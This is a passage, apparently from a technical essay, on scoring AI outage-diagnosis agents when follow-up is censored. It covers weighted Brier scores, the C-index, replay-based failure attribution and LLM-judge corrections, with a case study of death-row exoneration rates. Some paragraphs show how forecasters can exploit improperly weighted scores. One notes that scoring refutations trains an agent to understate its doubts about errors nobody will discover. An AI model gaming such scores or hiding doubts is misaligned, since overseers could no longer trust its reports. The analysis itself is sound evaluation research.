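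Researchers usually estimate a single *G* for all cases, which fails if follow-up differs between kinds of case. Suppose 100 of the verdicts concern databases and 100 concern networks, and engineers overturn 20 percent of each. The evaluator follows 80 percent of the database verdicts to day 90 but only 20 percent of the network verdicts, so the pooled figure is still one-half.

| | Database verdicts | Network verdicts |
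|---|---|---|
| Early refutations, counted once | 10 | 10 |
| Late refutations seen, counted twice | 8 | 2 |
| Standing at day 90, counted twice | 64 | 16 |
| Forecast with the best score | 16.9% | 30.4% |

An agent that correctly gave 20 percent to both would score worse than one that reported a large difference between them. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues with this kind of follow-up, a false distribution had a better Brier loss than the true one (0.204 versus 0.220). Weighting each kind of verdict by its own *G* fixes the problem in this example. But as Rindt and colleagues point out, the evaluator then needs a model of follow-up to grade a model of refutations, and also needs some way to choose the follow-up model.

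### When a case's features reveal its cut-off date

Adding features to the model of follow-up can make matters worse. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) studies data in which all follow-up ends on one calendar date, so each case's cut-off depends only on when it began. Suppose an agent's version number reveals roughly when it gave a verdict. A flexible model will learn that old verdicts are certain to reach day 90 and that recent ones cannot. Every resolved case then gets a weight of 1, so the score is the same as if pending verdicts had been left out.

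A forecaster with the same features can now exploit the score. The only recent verdicts that count toward the score are those that engineers have overturned, so the forecast that scores best for a recent verdict is a 100 percent chance of refutation. In the example with 200 verdicts, forecasting 100 percent for recent verdicts and 20 percent for old ones yields a loss of 0.145, compared with 0.204 for the honest forecast of 20 percent for every verdict.

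Kvamme and Borgan noticed the problem while predicting when customers of KKBox, a music-streaming service, would cancel. They compared a neural network that handled censoring correctly with one that dropped customers when their follow-up ended and therefore predicted too many cancellations. With pooled weights, the biased network scored better at long horizons. With weights based on customers' features, it generally scored worse, as it should, but it still scored better at the longest horizons.

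Their remedy, the administrative Brier score, keeps every case whose scheduled follow-up reaches the horizon, drops the others, and uses no weights. Of the 200 verdicts, it uses only the 100 old ones, 20 of which engineers overturned. The evaluator must also drop the 10 recent verdicts that engineers have already overturned, even though their outcomes are known, because keeping them caused the bias.

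This is probably the best choice for a team that records the date of every verdict and looks for refutations in the same way throughout. But it requires a known cut-off for every case, including those that engineers overturned early. It describes only the older verdicts, so if the team replaced the agent two months ago, a 90-day score doesn't cover the new one.

### Censoring the forecast before scoring it

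Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive all of these scores from the idea of censoring the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. Suppose follow-up ends on day 45. A forecast of 20 percent spread evenly over 90 days becomes 10 percent spread over the first 45 days and 90 percent for "still standing on day 45". The evaluator can apply any proper score to this shortened forecast, because follow-up to day 45 shows which of its outcomes happened.

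The evaluator often does not know the cut-off for an overturned verdict, because the team stopped following the verdict once they had the answer. In that case, Jonkers and colleagues average the score over every cut-off later than the refutation, weighting each by its probability. The table gives the results for three scores. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier losses over all horizons.

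| Score | Overturned on day *t* | Still standing when follow-up ends on day *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −ln *f*(*t*) | −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)) |
| Brier at horizon τ | (1 − *F*(τ))² × *G*(τ)/*G*(*t*) if *t* ≤ τ; otherwise *F*(τ)² | *F*(τ)² if *c* > τ; otherwise 0 |
| CRPS | ∫₀ᵗ *F*(*s*)² d*s* + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − *F*(*s*))² *G*(*s*)/*G*(*t*) d*s* | ∫₀ᶜ *F*(*s*)² d*s* |

They give similar formulas for the pinball score, which grades a forecast quantile such as the median time to refutation, and for the energy score, which can grade forecasts of several event times at once.

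The first row is the censored logarithmic score again. The second is the weighted Brier score multiplied by *G*(τ). This factor does not depend on the forecast, so it does not change which forecast is best for a given case. It keeps each case's weight at or below one, whereas the usual weights can become very large, but it also reduces the influence on the average of kinds of verdict that are rarely followed for long. If the evaluator knows every cut-off, a case whose follow-up ends before the horizon adds nothing to the Brier loss whatever the forecast, so the method gives the same ranking as the administrative Brier score.

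The weights must not come from the forecast being evaluated. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, extended four common scores to censored data and proved them proper when their weights use the true distribution of event times. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice it may be taken from the forecast being scored, which lets forecasters influence their own scores. Jonkers and colleagues tested this in simulations with four patterns of censoring. Their scores ranked the true forecast first under all four. With weights taken from each forecast, Yanagisawa's logarithmic score ranked the true forecast second under three of the patterns. Under one of those three, where the competing forecasts were designed to exploit the weights, Yanagisawa's Brier score ranked the true forecast last of five.

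These scores can assess a forecast only for times that follow-up can reach. A score is strictly proper if only the true distribution achieves the best expected result. Jonkers and colleagues prove that, with censored data, a forecast achieves the best expected score if and only if it matches the true distribution at every time that follow-up has some chance of reaching. Suppose no verdict has more than 90 days of follow-up. One agent predicts no refutations after day 90, and another predicts that engineers will overturn every verdict by the end of the year. If their predictions agree up to day 90, they get the same score. Adding more verdicts would not distinguish the agents unless some had longer follow-up.

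### The dispute over which scores are proper

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, agree that the censored logarithmic score and the weighted Brier score are strictly proper if every case eventually has the event and follow-up is unrelated to event times. But they argue that both can become improper, even if the evaluator knows *G* exactly, when some cases never have the event and are still event-free when the study ends. If they are right, this is a problem for evaluating verdicts, because engineers never overturn most of them.

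The argument seems to depend on leaving out cases that neither have the event nor drop out. The formula for the expected loss adds up only the cases that have the event at some time and the cases that drop out at some time, so the probabilities add up to less than 1. Real data include the omitted cases, because the evaluator records them as event-free on the last day of follow-up.

Suppose the evaluator scores the 200 verdicts at day 60, when the true chance of refutation is 13.3 percent. If the evaluator left out the 80 verdicts still standing on day 90, a forecast of 67 percent would score best, which matches the formula of Zobolas and colleagues. Including them makes 13.3 percent the best-scoring forecast. Verdicts that are never overturned therefore do not make these scores improper within the follow-up period. This agrees with the proof by Jonkers and colleagues and with Kvamme and Borgan's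 derivation, which requires only that *G* be above zero at the horizon.

Rindt and colleagues are stricter for a different reason. They call a score proper only if the true forecast gets the best expected score under every pattern of follow-up that satisfies conditional independence, so the failure of pooled weights disqualifies the usual Brier score. They acknowledge that the difficulty lies in estimating the weights rather than in the score itself. They also show that an earlier censored version of the CRPS is improper. It omits the ratio *G*(*s*)/*G*(*t*) from the table above, so it penalizes underconfidence in a refutation too heavily. In their example, a false forecast scored 1.65, better than the 3.88 for the true one.

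Zobolas and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the Brier score at late horizons distinguished poorly between good and bad models. They recommend using at least 50 to 100 test cases and, for a Brier score averaged over time, stopping at about the 80th percentile of follow-up. It makes sense to avoid late horizons because few cases reach them, so each one gets a large weight.

### Ranking models by the C-index

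Many researchers use none of these scores and rely instead on the C-index. Among pairs of cases in which one is known to have had the event first, the C-index is the share in which the model rated that case as riskier. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers on survival models from 2023 to 2025. About 72 percent either used measures that did not fully match their stated aim or did not handle censoring properly.

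The C-index depends only on how forecasts rank the cases, so an agent that gives three verdicts a 1, 2 and 3 percent chance of refutation gets the same score as one that gives them 30, 60 and 90 percent. A version that compares forecasts at the moment of each event can even give a false forecast a higher score than the true distribution. In an example by Rindt and colleagues, the false distribution scored 0.749 and the true one 0.541. That version rewards giving the lower chance of survival to whichever case is in more danger at that moment, even if that case has been much safer until then.

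Defenders of the C-index reply that models which rank cases better often do better on other measures too. Ranking may also be all a team needs, for instance if it has time to recheck only ten verdicts a week and wants to start with the most doubtful. Lillelund and colleagues accept the C-index for such uses. But if a team lets an agent act alone when its estimated chance of error is below 5 percent, that estimate needs to be accurate, and the C-index does not measure its accuracy.

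### Follow-up that depends on suspicion

All of these methods assume that verdicts with short follow-up resemble those with long follow-up, at least after adjusting for recorded features. This is reasonable if follow-up is short only because a verdict is recent, but much less so if engineers decide which cases to keep open, because they will probably keep open the ones they doubt.

Suppose engineers follow all 200 verdicts for 45 days, then keep watching only 90 of the 180 still standing. Watching all 180 would show 20 more overturned by day 90. The true 90-day overturn rate is therefore 20 percent in every row of the table.

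| How engineers choose which 90 to watch | Later refutations seen | Kaplan-Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They watch the verdicts they doubt | 16 | 26% |
| At random | 10 | 20% |
| They watch the simplest cases | 4 | 14% |

An evaluator who sees 10 later refutations cannot tell whether the engineers chose at random which verdicts to watch. If nobody knows how they chose, the 90 unwatched verdicts could include anywhere from 0 to 90 refutations, so the true rate could be anything from 15 to 60 percent. Lillelund and colleagues cite a more general 1975 result by the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis, which shows that censored data are not enough to determine how event times and follow-up are related without further assumptions.

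They also simulated how the usual measures behave, drawing event times from the same distribution throughout and changing only the way follow-up ended. As the dependence grew stronger, the model's true Brier loss, averaged over time, rose from 0.090 to 0.245, partly because the model was learning from increasingly misleading data. The estimates from censored data drifted away from the true values and sometimes improved while the model was getting worse.

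Lillelund and colleagues argue that such a bias can make comparisons between models unfair, though some researchers think it affects all models equally. For example, one agent might learn from the engineers' habits that doubtful cases stay open longer, and a biased score could reward it for that. The safest course is to fix the length of follow-up in advance, so that every verdict gets the same checks on the same schedule whether or not anyone doubts it. If that is impossible, engineers can record their doubts, and the evaluator can estimate *G* separately for doubted and trusted verdicts.

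### Wrong verdicts that nobody exposes

Even perfect follow-up would show only which verdicts people overturn. If an agent blames a memory leak for a failure, and a restart fixes the symptom and the failure never returns, nobody has a reason to reopen the case. The verdict will stand however long the follow-up lasts, whether or not there was a leak.

Let *w* be the share of verdicts that are wrong, and let *e*(*t*) be the chance that someone has exposed a wrong verdict by day *t*. If engineers never overturn a right verdict, the share overturned by day *t* is

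*w* × *e*(*t*).

Survival analysis estimates the share of verdicts that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors that engineers catch. A refutation rate of 20 percent at 90 days could mean that 20 percent of verdicts are wrong and engineers catch them all, that 40 percent are wrong and engineers catch half, or that every verdict is wrong and engineers catch one in five.

Longer follow-up helps only with errors that would eventually come to light. Suppose the refutation rate rises to 25 percent after six months and then stops rising. That level is a minimum for the share of wrong verdicts. The true share could be higher, because the rate would also stop rising if the remaining errors left no trace, or if the logs needed to detect them expired after six months. To estimate how many of the unrefuted verdicts are wrong, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a random audit of those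 verdicts.

Whether a score counts all errors or only the discovered ones affects what an agent should report. Suppose an agent believes that a verdict has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and that engineers expose half of such errors within 90 days. It should then forecast a 20 percent chance of refutation in that period. If an evaluator scores the 40 percent as a forecast of refutation, the agent will look too cautious, and training on that score would teach it to report 20 percent. The score would be proper for refutations, but it would teach the agent to hide its doubts about errors that nobody is likely to discover.

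### False convictions on death row

In the best-known use of survival analysis to estimate hidden errors, *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) estimated that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. A conviction is a verdict of fault in the original sense, and it is refuted by an exoneration, an official decision that the defendant is no longer legally guilty.

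Gross and colleagues studied all 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, exonerations had begun for 117, or 1.6 percent. This understates the rate of error, partly because many of the sentences were recent and partly because courts had moved 2,675 people off death row to ordinary prison terms. Lawyers and judges look much harder for mistakes while a defendant faces execution than they do once that threat is gone. They found that leaving death row cut the rate of exoneration to about one-eighth of what it had been.

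They therefore counted follow-up only while a defendant was under threat of execution. Of the 117 exonerations, 107 resulted from proceedings that began during that time. Everyone else was censored when they left death row through resentencing, execution or natural death, or at the end of 2004 if they were still there. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was that 4.1 percent (confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2 percent) would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat for 21.4 years.

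This requires that the people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think that is false, for two reasons that have opposite effects. Courts try hardest to avoid executing the innocent, so those executed were probably less likely to be innocent. For the same reason, judges who doubted a prisoner's guilt may have reduced the sentence to life in prison, so those resentenced were probably more likely to be innocent.

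To see how much this matters, they estimated that by 21.4 years after conviction, about 2.2 percent of defendants had been exonerated while under threat of execution, 23.8 percent had been executed and 48.3 percent had been resentenced. The table assumes that no executed defendant would have been exonerated, and varies the chance of exoneration for those who were resentenced.

| Chance that a resentenced defendant would have been exonerated on death row | Overall rate |
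|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 2.2% | 3.3% |
| 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 4.4% | 4.3% |

Gross and colleagues report 4.4 percent for the last row, though the rounded figures give 4.3. They consider that row reasonable and so call 4.1 percent conservative. Whether it is conservative depends on how strongly judges' doubts influenced resentencing. If leaving death row were unrelated to innocence, the 4.1 percent estimate would imply that about 2.6 percent of those executed or resentenced would otherwise have been exonerated. If none of those executed would have been, the same estimate would require a figure of 3.9 percent for the resentenced, which is one and a half times as high. Gross and colleagues offer a good deal of anecdotal evidence that judges consider possible innocence, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

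Exoneration is also an imperfect check on innocence. If 10 percent of the exonerated were guilty, the 4.1 percent estimate would fall to 3.7 percent, and if 20 percent were, to 3.3 percent. The opposite error, counting innocent people as guilty, is probably larger. The estimate assumes that every innocent person who spends 21.4 years under threat of execution will be exonerated. If the chance were one-half, the rate would be 8.2 percent. This is the same problem as with *w* and *e*(*t*), and it cannot be solved with the data available. A reviewer suggested modelling separately whether a defendant ever gets a serious campaign for exoneration, but Gross and colleagues lacked the data to do this well.

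Cassell argues in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?* that scholars greatly exaggerate the problem, and estimates a rate of 0.016 to 0.062 percent for violent crimes. This does not directly contradict the 4.1 percent from Gross and colleagues, because it covers all convictions for violent crime, most of which follow guilty pleas. Gross and colleagues also say that their result does not apply to other crimes. Cassell's stricter definition of innocence matters more here, since it includes only people who did not commit the crime, whereas an exoneration can also follow from a finding that the evidence was too weak.

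Cassell's range includes 0.027 percent, a figure that Justice Antonin Scalia cited in a 2006 Supreme Court opinion. It is the number of known exonerations divided by the number of all felony convictions, so it treats every conviction that nobody has re-examined as correct. This is the same mistake as counting pending verdicts as right, but far larger, because lawyers rarely re-examine ordinary convictions. Zalman and Norris (2021), in *Measuring Innocence*, call exoneration the best available measure of innocence, but note that the known cases are only those that somebody reinvestigated and then won in court.

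Estimates for other groups of convictions can be much higher. The Urban Institute put the rate at 11.6 percent for a set of old convictions in Virginia. Gross (2017), in *Comment*, warns that this may be too high for the state as a whole, because in many murder cases no material was sent for forensic testing, and those cases may have involved fewer innocent defendants. Gross still regards the death-row figure as the best estimate for any kind of conviction.

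Evaluators of outage agents could likewise count follow-up only while people are able and motivated to find a mistake. If logs expire after 45 days and nobody can overturn a verdict without them, follow-up should end on day 45, even if the ticket stays in the database for years. Otherwise a verdict that nobody can check any longer will appear to have survived further scrutiny, and deleting logs will lower the agent's measured error rate.

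## When acting on a verdict creates or destroys the evidence

Engineers usually act on a verdict long before anyone confirms it. If an agent blames a memory leak, they restart the server, and if the outage ends, they tend to conclude that the agent was right. The more often a restart also ends outages with other causes, the less the recovery supports the agent's diagnosis.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is right to blame a memory leak. Suppose also that a restart cures 95 percent of outages caused by a leak and 60 percent of other outages. Of 200 outages, half of each kind, a restart would cure 95 + 60 = 155, of which 95 (61 percent) had a leak. So a successful restart raises the engineer's estimate only from 50 to 61 percent. Fixing the line of code that leaks memory might also cure 95 percent of outages caused by a leak, but only 5 percent of others.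 If that fix works, the estimate rises to 95 percent.

| Repair | Works if the agent is right | Works if it is wrong | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Targeted fix | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Targeted fix, when 20% of outages clear anyway | 96% | 24% | 80% | 5% |

A success multiplies the odds that the agent is right by the first percentage divided by the second. That ratio is about 1.6 for the restart and 19 for the targeted fix. A repair that works whatever the cause is ideal for ending an outage, but its success is not evidence for or against the diagnosis. Its failure can be more informative, as the 11 percent in the first row shows.

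The last row matters because about one in five severe incidents at Microsoft recovered without help. Engineers can also weaken the evidence by doing two things at once, as when reversing the 1:40 release also restarted the checkout software. The case against the release would have been much stronger if they had first only restarted the software, seen the failure return, and then stopped it by reversing the release.

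### Grading by the repair

Some benchmarks use a repair as the reference standard. In TraceRoot, the benchmark introduced in *Executable Ground Truth* (C and Yashwanth), an agent gets the logs of a failed application and edits the faulty source file. A program then recreates the incident to test the patch, so no LLM judge is needed. Three reasoning models repaired all five incidents. Three models without reasoning repaired one each, mainly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to separate good agents, since an agent that repairs only 55 percent of such incidents would still pass all five about one time in twenty. A patch might also pass by suppressing an error instead of removing its cause.

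Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, graded verdicts against repairs that engineers had already made. They took 12 solved incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks and gave agents the code as it stood just before each fix. A team of specialized agents named a file changed by the fix among its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. This two-case difference could easily be chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the team and $0.94 for the single agent.

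Two engineers who knew the fixes then judged the team's explanations. The first accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases, and the second did so in 4. In three cases, the team had found the right file or module, but both engineers rejected every explanation because the mechanism was wrong. In another case, both accepted an explanation that named none of the right code, perhaps because the fix covered 17 files.

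An explanation can also have the right mechanism in the wrong place. One truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that marked a forbidden drop-off. The person who reported the problem thought the speed control lacked a margin between its switching points. A margin was missing, but from a different component, which stopped checking for dangerous ground whenever the truck briefly went too fast. The single agent followed the reporter's theory, and none of its explanations matched the fix. Evaluators should score location and mechanism separately, because a verdict can be right about one and wrong about the other.

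### Editing one step and replaying the run

A failed agent run is easier to experiment on than an outage, because a developer can go back to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue. In *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model identifies a suspected step and rewrites the instruction or plan there, and the agents then run the rest of the task three times. If at least two runs succeed, the diagnosis counts as validated. If fewer succeed although the agents mostly followed the new instruction, the diagnosis counts as partially validated if they got clearly further than before, and as refuted if they did not. All other cases count as inconclusive.

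| Web research tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Many results were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one run, the browsing agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three of the inconclusive cases. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis unless someone checks that the agent carried it out.

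The validated diagnoses raise a different doubt, because the agents might have succeeded on another try anyway. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failed tasks without changing anything and got the same failure only 68 percent of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Holding the early steps fixed raised this to 81 percent. Most of the runs that went differently still failed, though. No method that reran the whole task repaired more than 6.9 percent of failures within three attempts, whereas a single edit at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 percent.

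Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this luck directly. Their agents handle refunds and stock for a simulated online shop. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and replaces the action there, and the original agent continues from that point five times. As a placebo, the researchers also replay the agent's original action at the same step five times. The score is

success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

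Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, though the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Its success rate was 55.8 percent with its new actions and 4.5 percent with the placebo, for a score of 51.3 points. Replaying the original action at a random step succeeded far more often than the placebo, 27.7 percent of the time, probably because restarting from an early step lets the agent remake its later decisions. *Causal Agent Replay* describes the same problem. Resampling an early, irrelevant step also resamples the decisive one, so both appear to matter. Its rule is to blame the latest step at which a fresh decision still has a detectable effect.

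Ma and colleagues had no placebo. If each rerun had a 27.7 percent chance of succeeding by luck, a useless edit would pass their two-out-of-three test 19 percent of the time, which is more than the share of diagnoses validated in the first two rows of the table. At the rate Luan and colleagues found for whole reruns, it would pass well under 1 percent of the time. Luan and colleagues used similar tasks and one similar agent system, so luck probably explains few of the validated diagnoses, but only a placebo could confirm that.

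### What a successful replay proves

A replay that beats its placebo shows that a particular change at a particular step helps the agent succeed, but not that the run first went wrong there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run. In one of their actual runs, correcting an email at step 43 worked in five continuations out of five, against one for the placebo, and making the agent look up an order at step 34 worked in three out of five, against none. Either change is useful to an operator, but the replays do not establish which step caused the failure.

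An edit may also succeed because it contains the answer, even if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly blame the agent's search but work out the correct refund itself and write it into the replacement action. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by removing or shortening free text so that the model cannot send the agent instructions, but it can still supply a correct amount. A run may also fail after a correct diagnosis. All 13 models failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs, and in a run with several independent mistakes, correcting one may not be enough.

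All of this assumes that the replay restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption in an environment where software tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The copies always matched one another, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem. The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference.

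A replay can produce the same result as the original run and still leave the system in a different state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs and fully reproduced 42 with the declared settings, or 68 when they reset the random-number generator before every step. Most mismatches were harmless differences in the text about when a login expired. In four runs, however, the printed output and the final grade matched but the database contents differed, which could affect an agent that continued from there.

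Editing an agent's history does not undo its past actions. If the agent has already paid a refund, deleting the mistake from its record does not return the money. Testers can reverse the payment in a simulator, but outside one they often get only one attempt to test a verdict.

### Treatments that erase the outcome

Some actions destroy the evidence, such as a restart that wipes the memory that would have shown a leak. Others prevent the outcome that would have tested the verdict. For example, doctors must judge whether patients in a coma after cardiac arrest could recover. If they decide a patient will not and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and no one learns whether the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* examines 2,497 such patients from one American medical center.

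| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Regained consciousness and left hospital alive | 726 |
| Did not recover consciousness, or became brain-dead | 342 |
| Died after doctors withdrew life support | 867 |
| Had organ failure or another arrest before recovery could be judged | 562 |

It is unknown whether the 1,429 patients in the last two rows would have recovered with continued treatment. Without assumptions about them, the share of all patients who could have recovered is anywhere from 29 to 86 percent.

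Three to five experts read an anonymized summary of each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and surviving to leave hospital if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges between "no chance" and "more likely than not", and most estimates were 1 percent or less. The researchers averaged the estimates for each patient and used them to evaluate prediction models, measuring the average gap between the model's probability and the experts'. They evaluated the models separately on patients with known outcomes, using AUC and the Brier score.

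| How the model was trained | AUC, known outcomes | Brier loss, known outcomes | Gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Also moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Also strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models rank the patients with known outcomes about equally well, so an evaluator who looked only at AUC would see little difference. But the more closely a model matches the experts, the worse its probabilities are for these patients. Predicting the average recovery rate of 68 percent for every one of them would have scored 0.218, better than either aligned model.

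Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the training method, which also gives extra weight to known patients who did not recover. The strongly aligned model counts each of them 32 times, which by itself would turn a true 68 percent chance of recovery into a forecast of about 6 percent. A simpler model that used the experts' averages as training targets had a Brier loss of 0.173 and a gap of 16 points. There is still a trade-off, but it is milder than it appears in the last row of the table.

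### Self-fulfilling verdicts

Withdrawing life support can make a pessimistic verdict appear correct. Suppose doctors judge that 100 patients will not recover, but 10 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If the doctors withdraw life support from all 100, every patient dies, and the verdicts look 100 percent accurate instead of 90 percent. If they continue treatment for 20 patients chosen at random, about two will recover. The verdicts will then look about 98 percent accurate across all 100 patients, but accuracy among the 20 treated patients will be about 90 percent, the true figure.

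A verdict can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when acting on it brings about the predicted outcome. A model trained to predict deaths among patients on life support would partly learn which patients doctors tend to give up on. If doctors then relied on its forecasts, they would withdraw life support from more patients of the same kind, and the new deaths would seem to confirm the model. Something similar happens if an agent declares a database beyond repair and engineers replace it with a backup, because nobody finds out whether they could have saved it. A good warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. If an agent warns that a disk will be full by midnight and engineers clear it, the disk never fills, and a simple scoring method would count the warning as a false alarm.

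Expert estimates can draw attention to the problem but cannot show who was right. The experts may have learned their pessimism from hospitals where doctors withdrew life support from similar patients. If some patients really had a 10 percent chance and the experts estimated 1 percent, a model that correctly predicted 10 percent would be penalized. Disagreement among the experts is not necessarily error, since even a perfect reading of the evidence may leave the outcome uncertain. The researchers therefore describe their measure as agreement with expert belief, not accuracy.

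A partial check would be to mix in patients whose outcomes are known and compare the experts' probabilities with what happened. Even good results would not fully apply to patients whose outcomes are unknown, because the patients with known outcomes are mostly those whom doctors had not given up on.

### Retraining on outcomes the model selected

These errors can become permanent when a team keeps retraining a model on only the outcomes that the model's decisions revealed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this problem in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In performative prediction, a prediction changes what it predicts, as when a high-risk forecast leads to early treatment that prevents the disease. If developers see every outcome and people's behavior changes only a little when the model does, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that fits the outcomes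 it helps to produce. If the labels are selective, meaning that the model's decisions determine which outcomes developers see, retraining can end far from that stable model, even if the predictions change nobody's behavior.

Their proof uses a small example, which can be put in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. Nine in ten are type A and the rest are type B. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can range from 0 to, say, 3. It predicts that a type B applicant will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and a type A applicant with one minus that probability. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 percent.

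If the lender could see what every applicant would do, the best available θ would be 0, which gives both types a 50 percent chance of repaying, and everyone would get a loan. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, only type B applicants get loans. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to 3. The model now gives type B a 95 percent chance of repaying and type A a 5 percent chance, and no type A applicant ever gets the loan that would show the mistake.

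The example is extreme because the model cannot rate both types highly. More flexible models can avoid this failure, but they still have to extrapolate to cases unlike their training data. An outage agent could make a similar mistake if it dismissed every warning about expiring certificates. Engineers would investigate only the other warnings, so retraining on their findings would never correct the mistake.

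As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lowest and highest plausible repayment chance for each rejected applicant, and training the model against something close to the worst case in that range. Suppose retraining with all the outcomes would multiply the model's distance from the stable model by a factor η below 1 each round, and using ranges instead shifts each result by at most κ. Then its eventual distance is at most κ/(1 − η). If η is 0.5 and κ is 0.1, this bound is 0.2.

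In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did. However, producing narrow ranges requires knowing how much repayment chances can differ between similar applicants, and data on accepted applicants alone are not enough to determine that. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this difference from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

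### Acting at random in some cases

Random acceptance works because it produces outcomes for cases the model did not select. Randomly auditing the alerts an outage agent dismisses does the same without making service worse for customers.

Randomly withholding a repair is harder to justify than running extra checks, but it can show how often a problem would have cleared without the repair, which extra checks cannot. Suppose an agent normally restarts a service at once, but waits two minutes first in a randomly chosen tenth of minor outages. If 40 of 200 delayed outages clear during the wait, the team can estimate that 20 percent of minor outages clear within two minutes without a restart, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The team needs that estimate to judge how strongly a successful repair supports a diagnosis. A two-minute delay may be acceptable for a slow product page, but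 not for a system that handles emergency calls.

Medical trials usually randomize treatment only when experts are unsure which option is better. A team could follow the same principle by choosing at random between two repairs that engineers consider equally good, or by randomizing only close decisions. This risks little, but it also teaches the team little about the verdicts people are sure of, which are the most likely to be self-fulfilling. Randomly accepting loan applicants can also hurt them. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, credit scores fall for people who are more likely than not to default, and they fall further the more readily the model would accept those people. The researchers leave the social harm of such exploration to future work.

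Withdrawing life support from coma patients at random would be indefensible, and continuing it at random could prolong treatment that a patient would have refused. With families' consent, a trial might compare different waiting periods before the decision. Doctors and hospitals already differ in when they withdraw life support, so researchers can compare them much as they compare strict and lenient judges. But patients aren't assigned to hospitals at random, so if more patients recover where doctors wait longer, the reason could be that those hospitals treat healthier patients.

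## Estimating accuracy from several fallible judges

When nobody can observe the right answer, an evaluator can still ask judges, such as LLMs, whether the agent's verdict is correct. Each judge makes mistakes, so the share of verdicts it passes is not the agent's accuracy. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct that share. With three or more judges and a strong assumption about how they err, the evaluator can estimate the error rates without knowing any right answers.

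### One judge with known error rates

Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of right verdicts (its sensitivity) and rejects 80 percent of wrong ones (its specificity), so it passes the other 20 percent. It passes 70 percent of an agent's verdicts. If θ is the agent's true accuracy, then

0.70 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives (0.70 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 71.4 percent. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction from the discussion of random audits. Epidemiologists devised it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to LLM judges and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

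The denominator, here 0.7, is the gap between the judge's pass rates for right and wrong verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate varies inversely with the square of this gap. A judge with a gap of 0.2 would therefore need about twelve times as much data for the same precision.

The human labels that evaluators use to estimate a judge's error rates can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues show how to account for this when the labelers' error rates are known, but their method requires that the labelers and the judge make mistakes independently.

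### When the error rates change with the agent

A judge reads an agent's trace, the record of its steps, and may grade long traces less reliably than short ones. Suppose the agent above produces long traces, and the judge passes only 60 percent of the agent's correct verdicts. If the agent's accuracy is still 71.4 percent, the judge passes 0.714 × 0.6 + 0.286 × 0.2, or 48.6 percent, of all the agent's verdicts. The old correction then gives an estimated accuracy of (0.486 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 41 percent.

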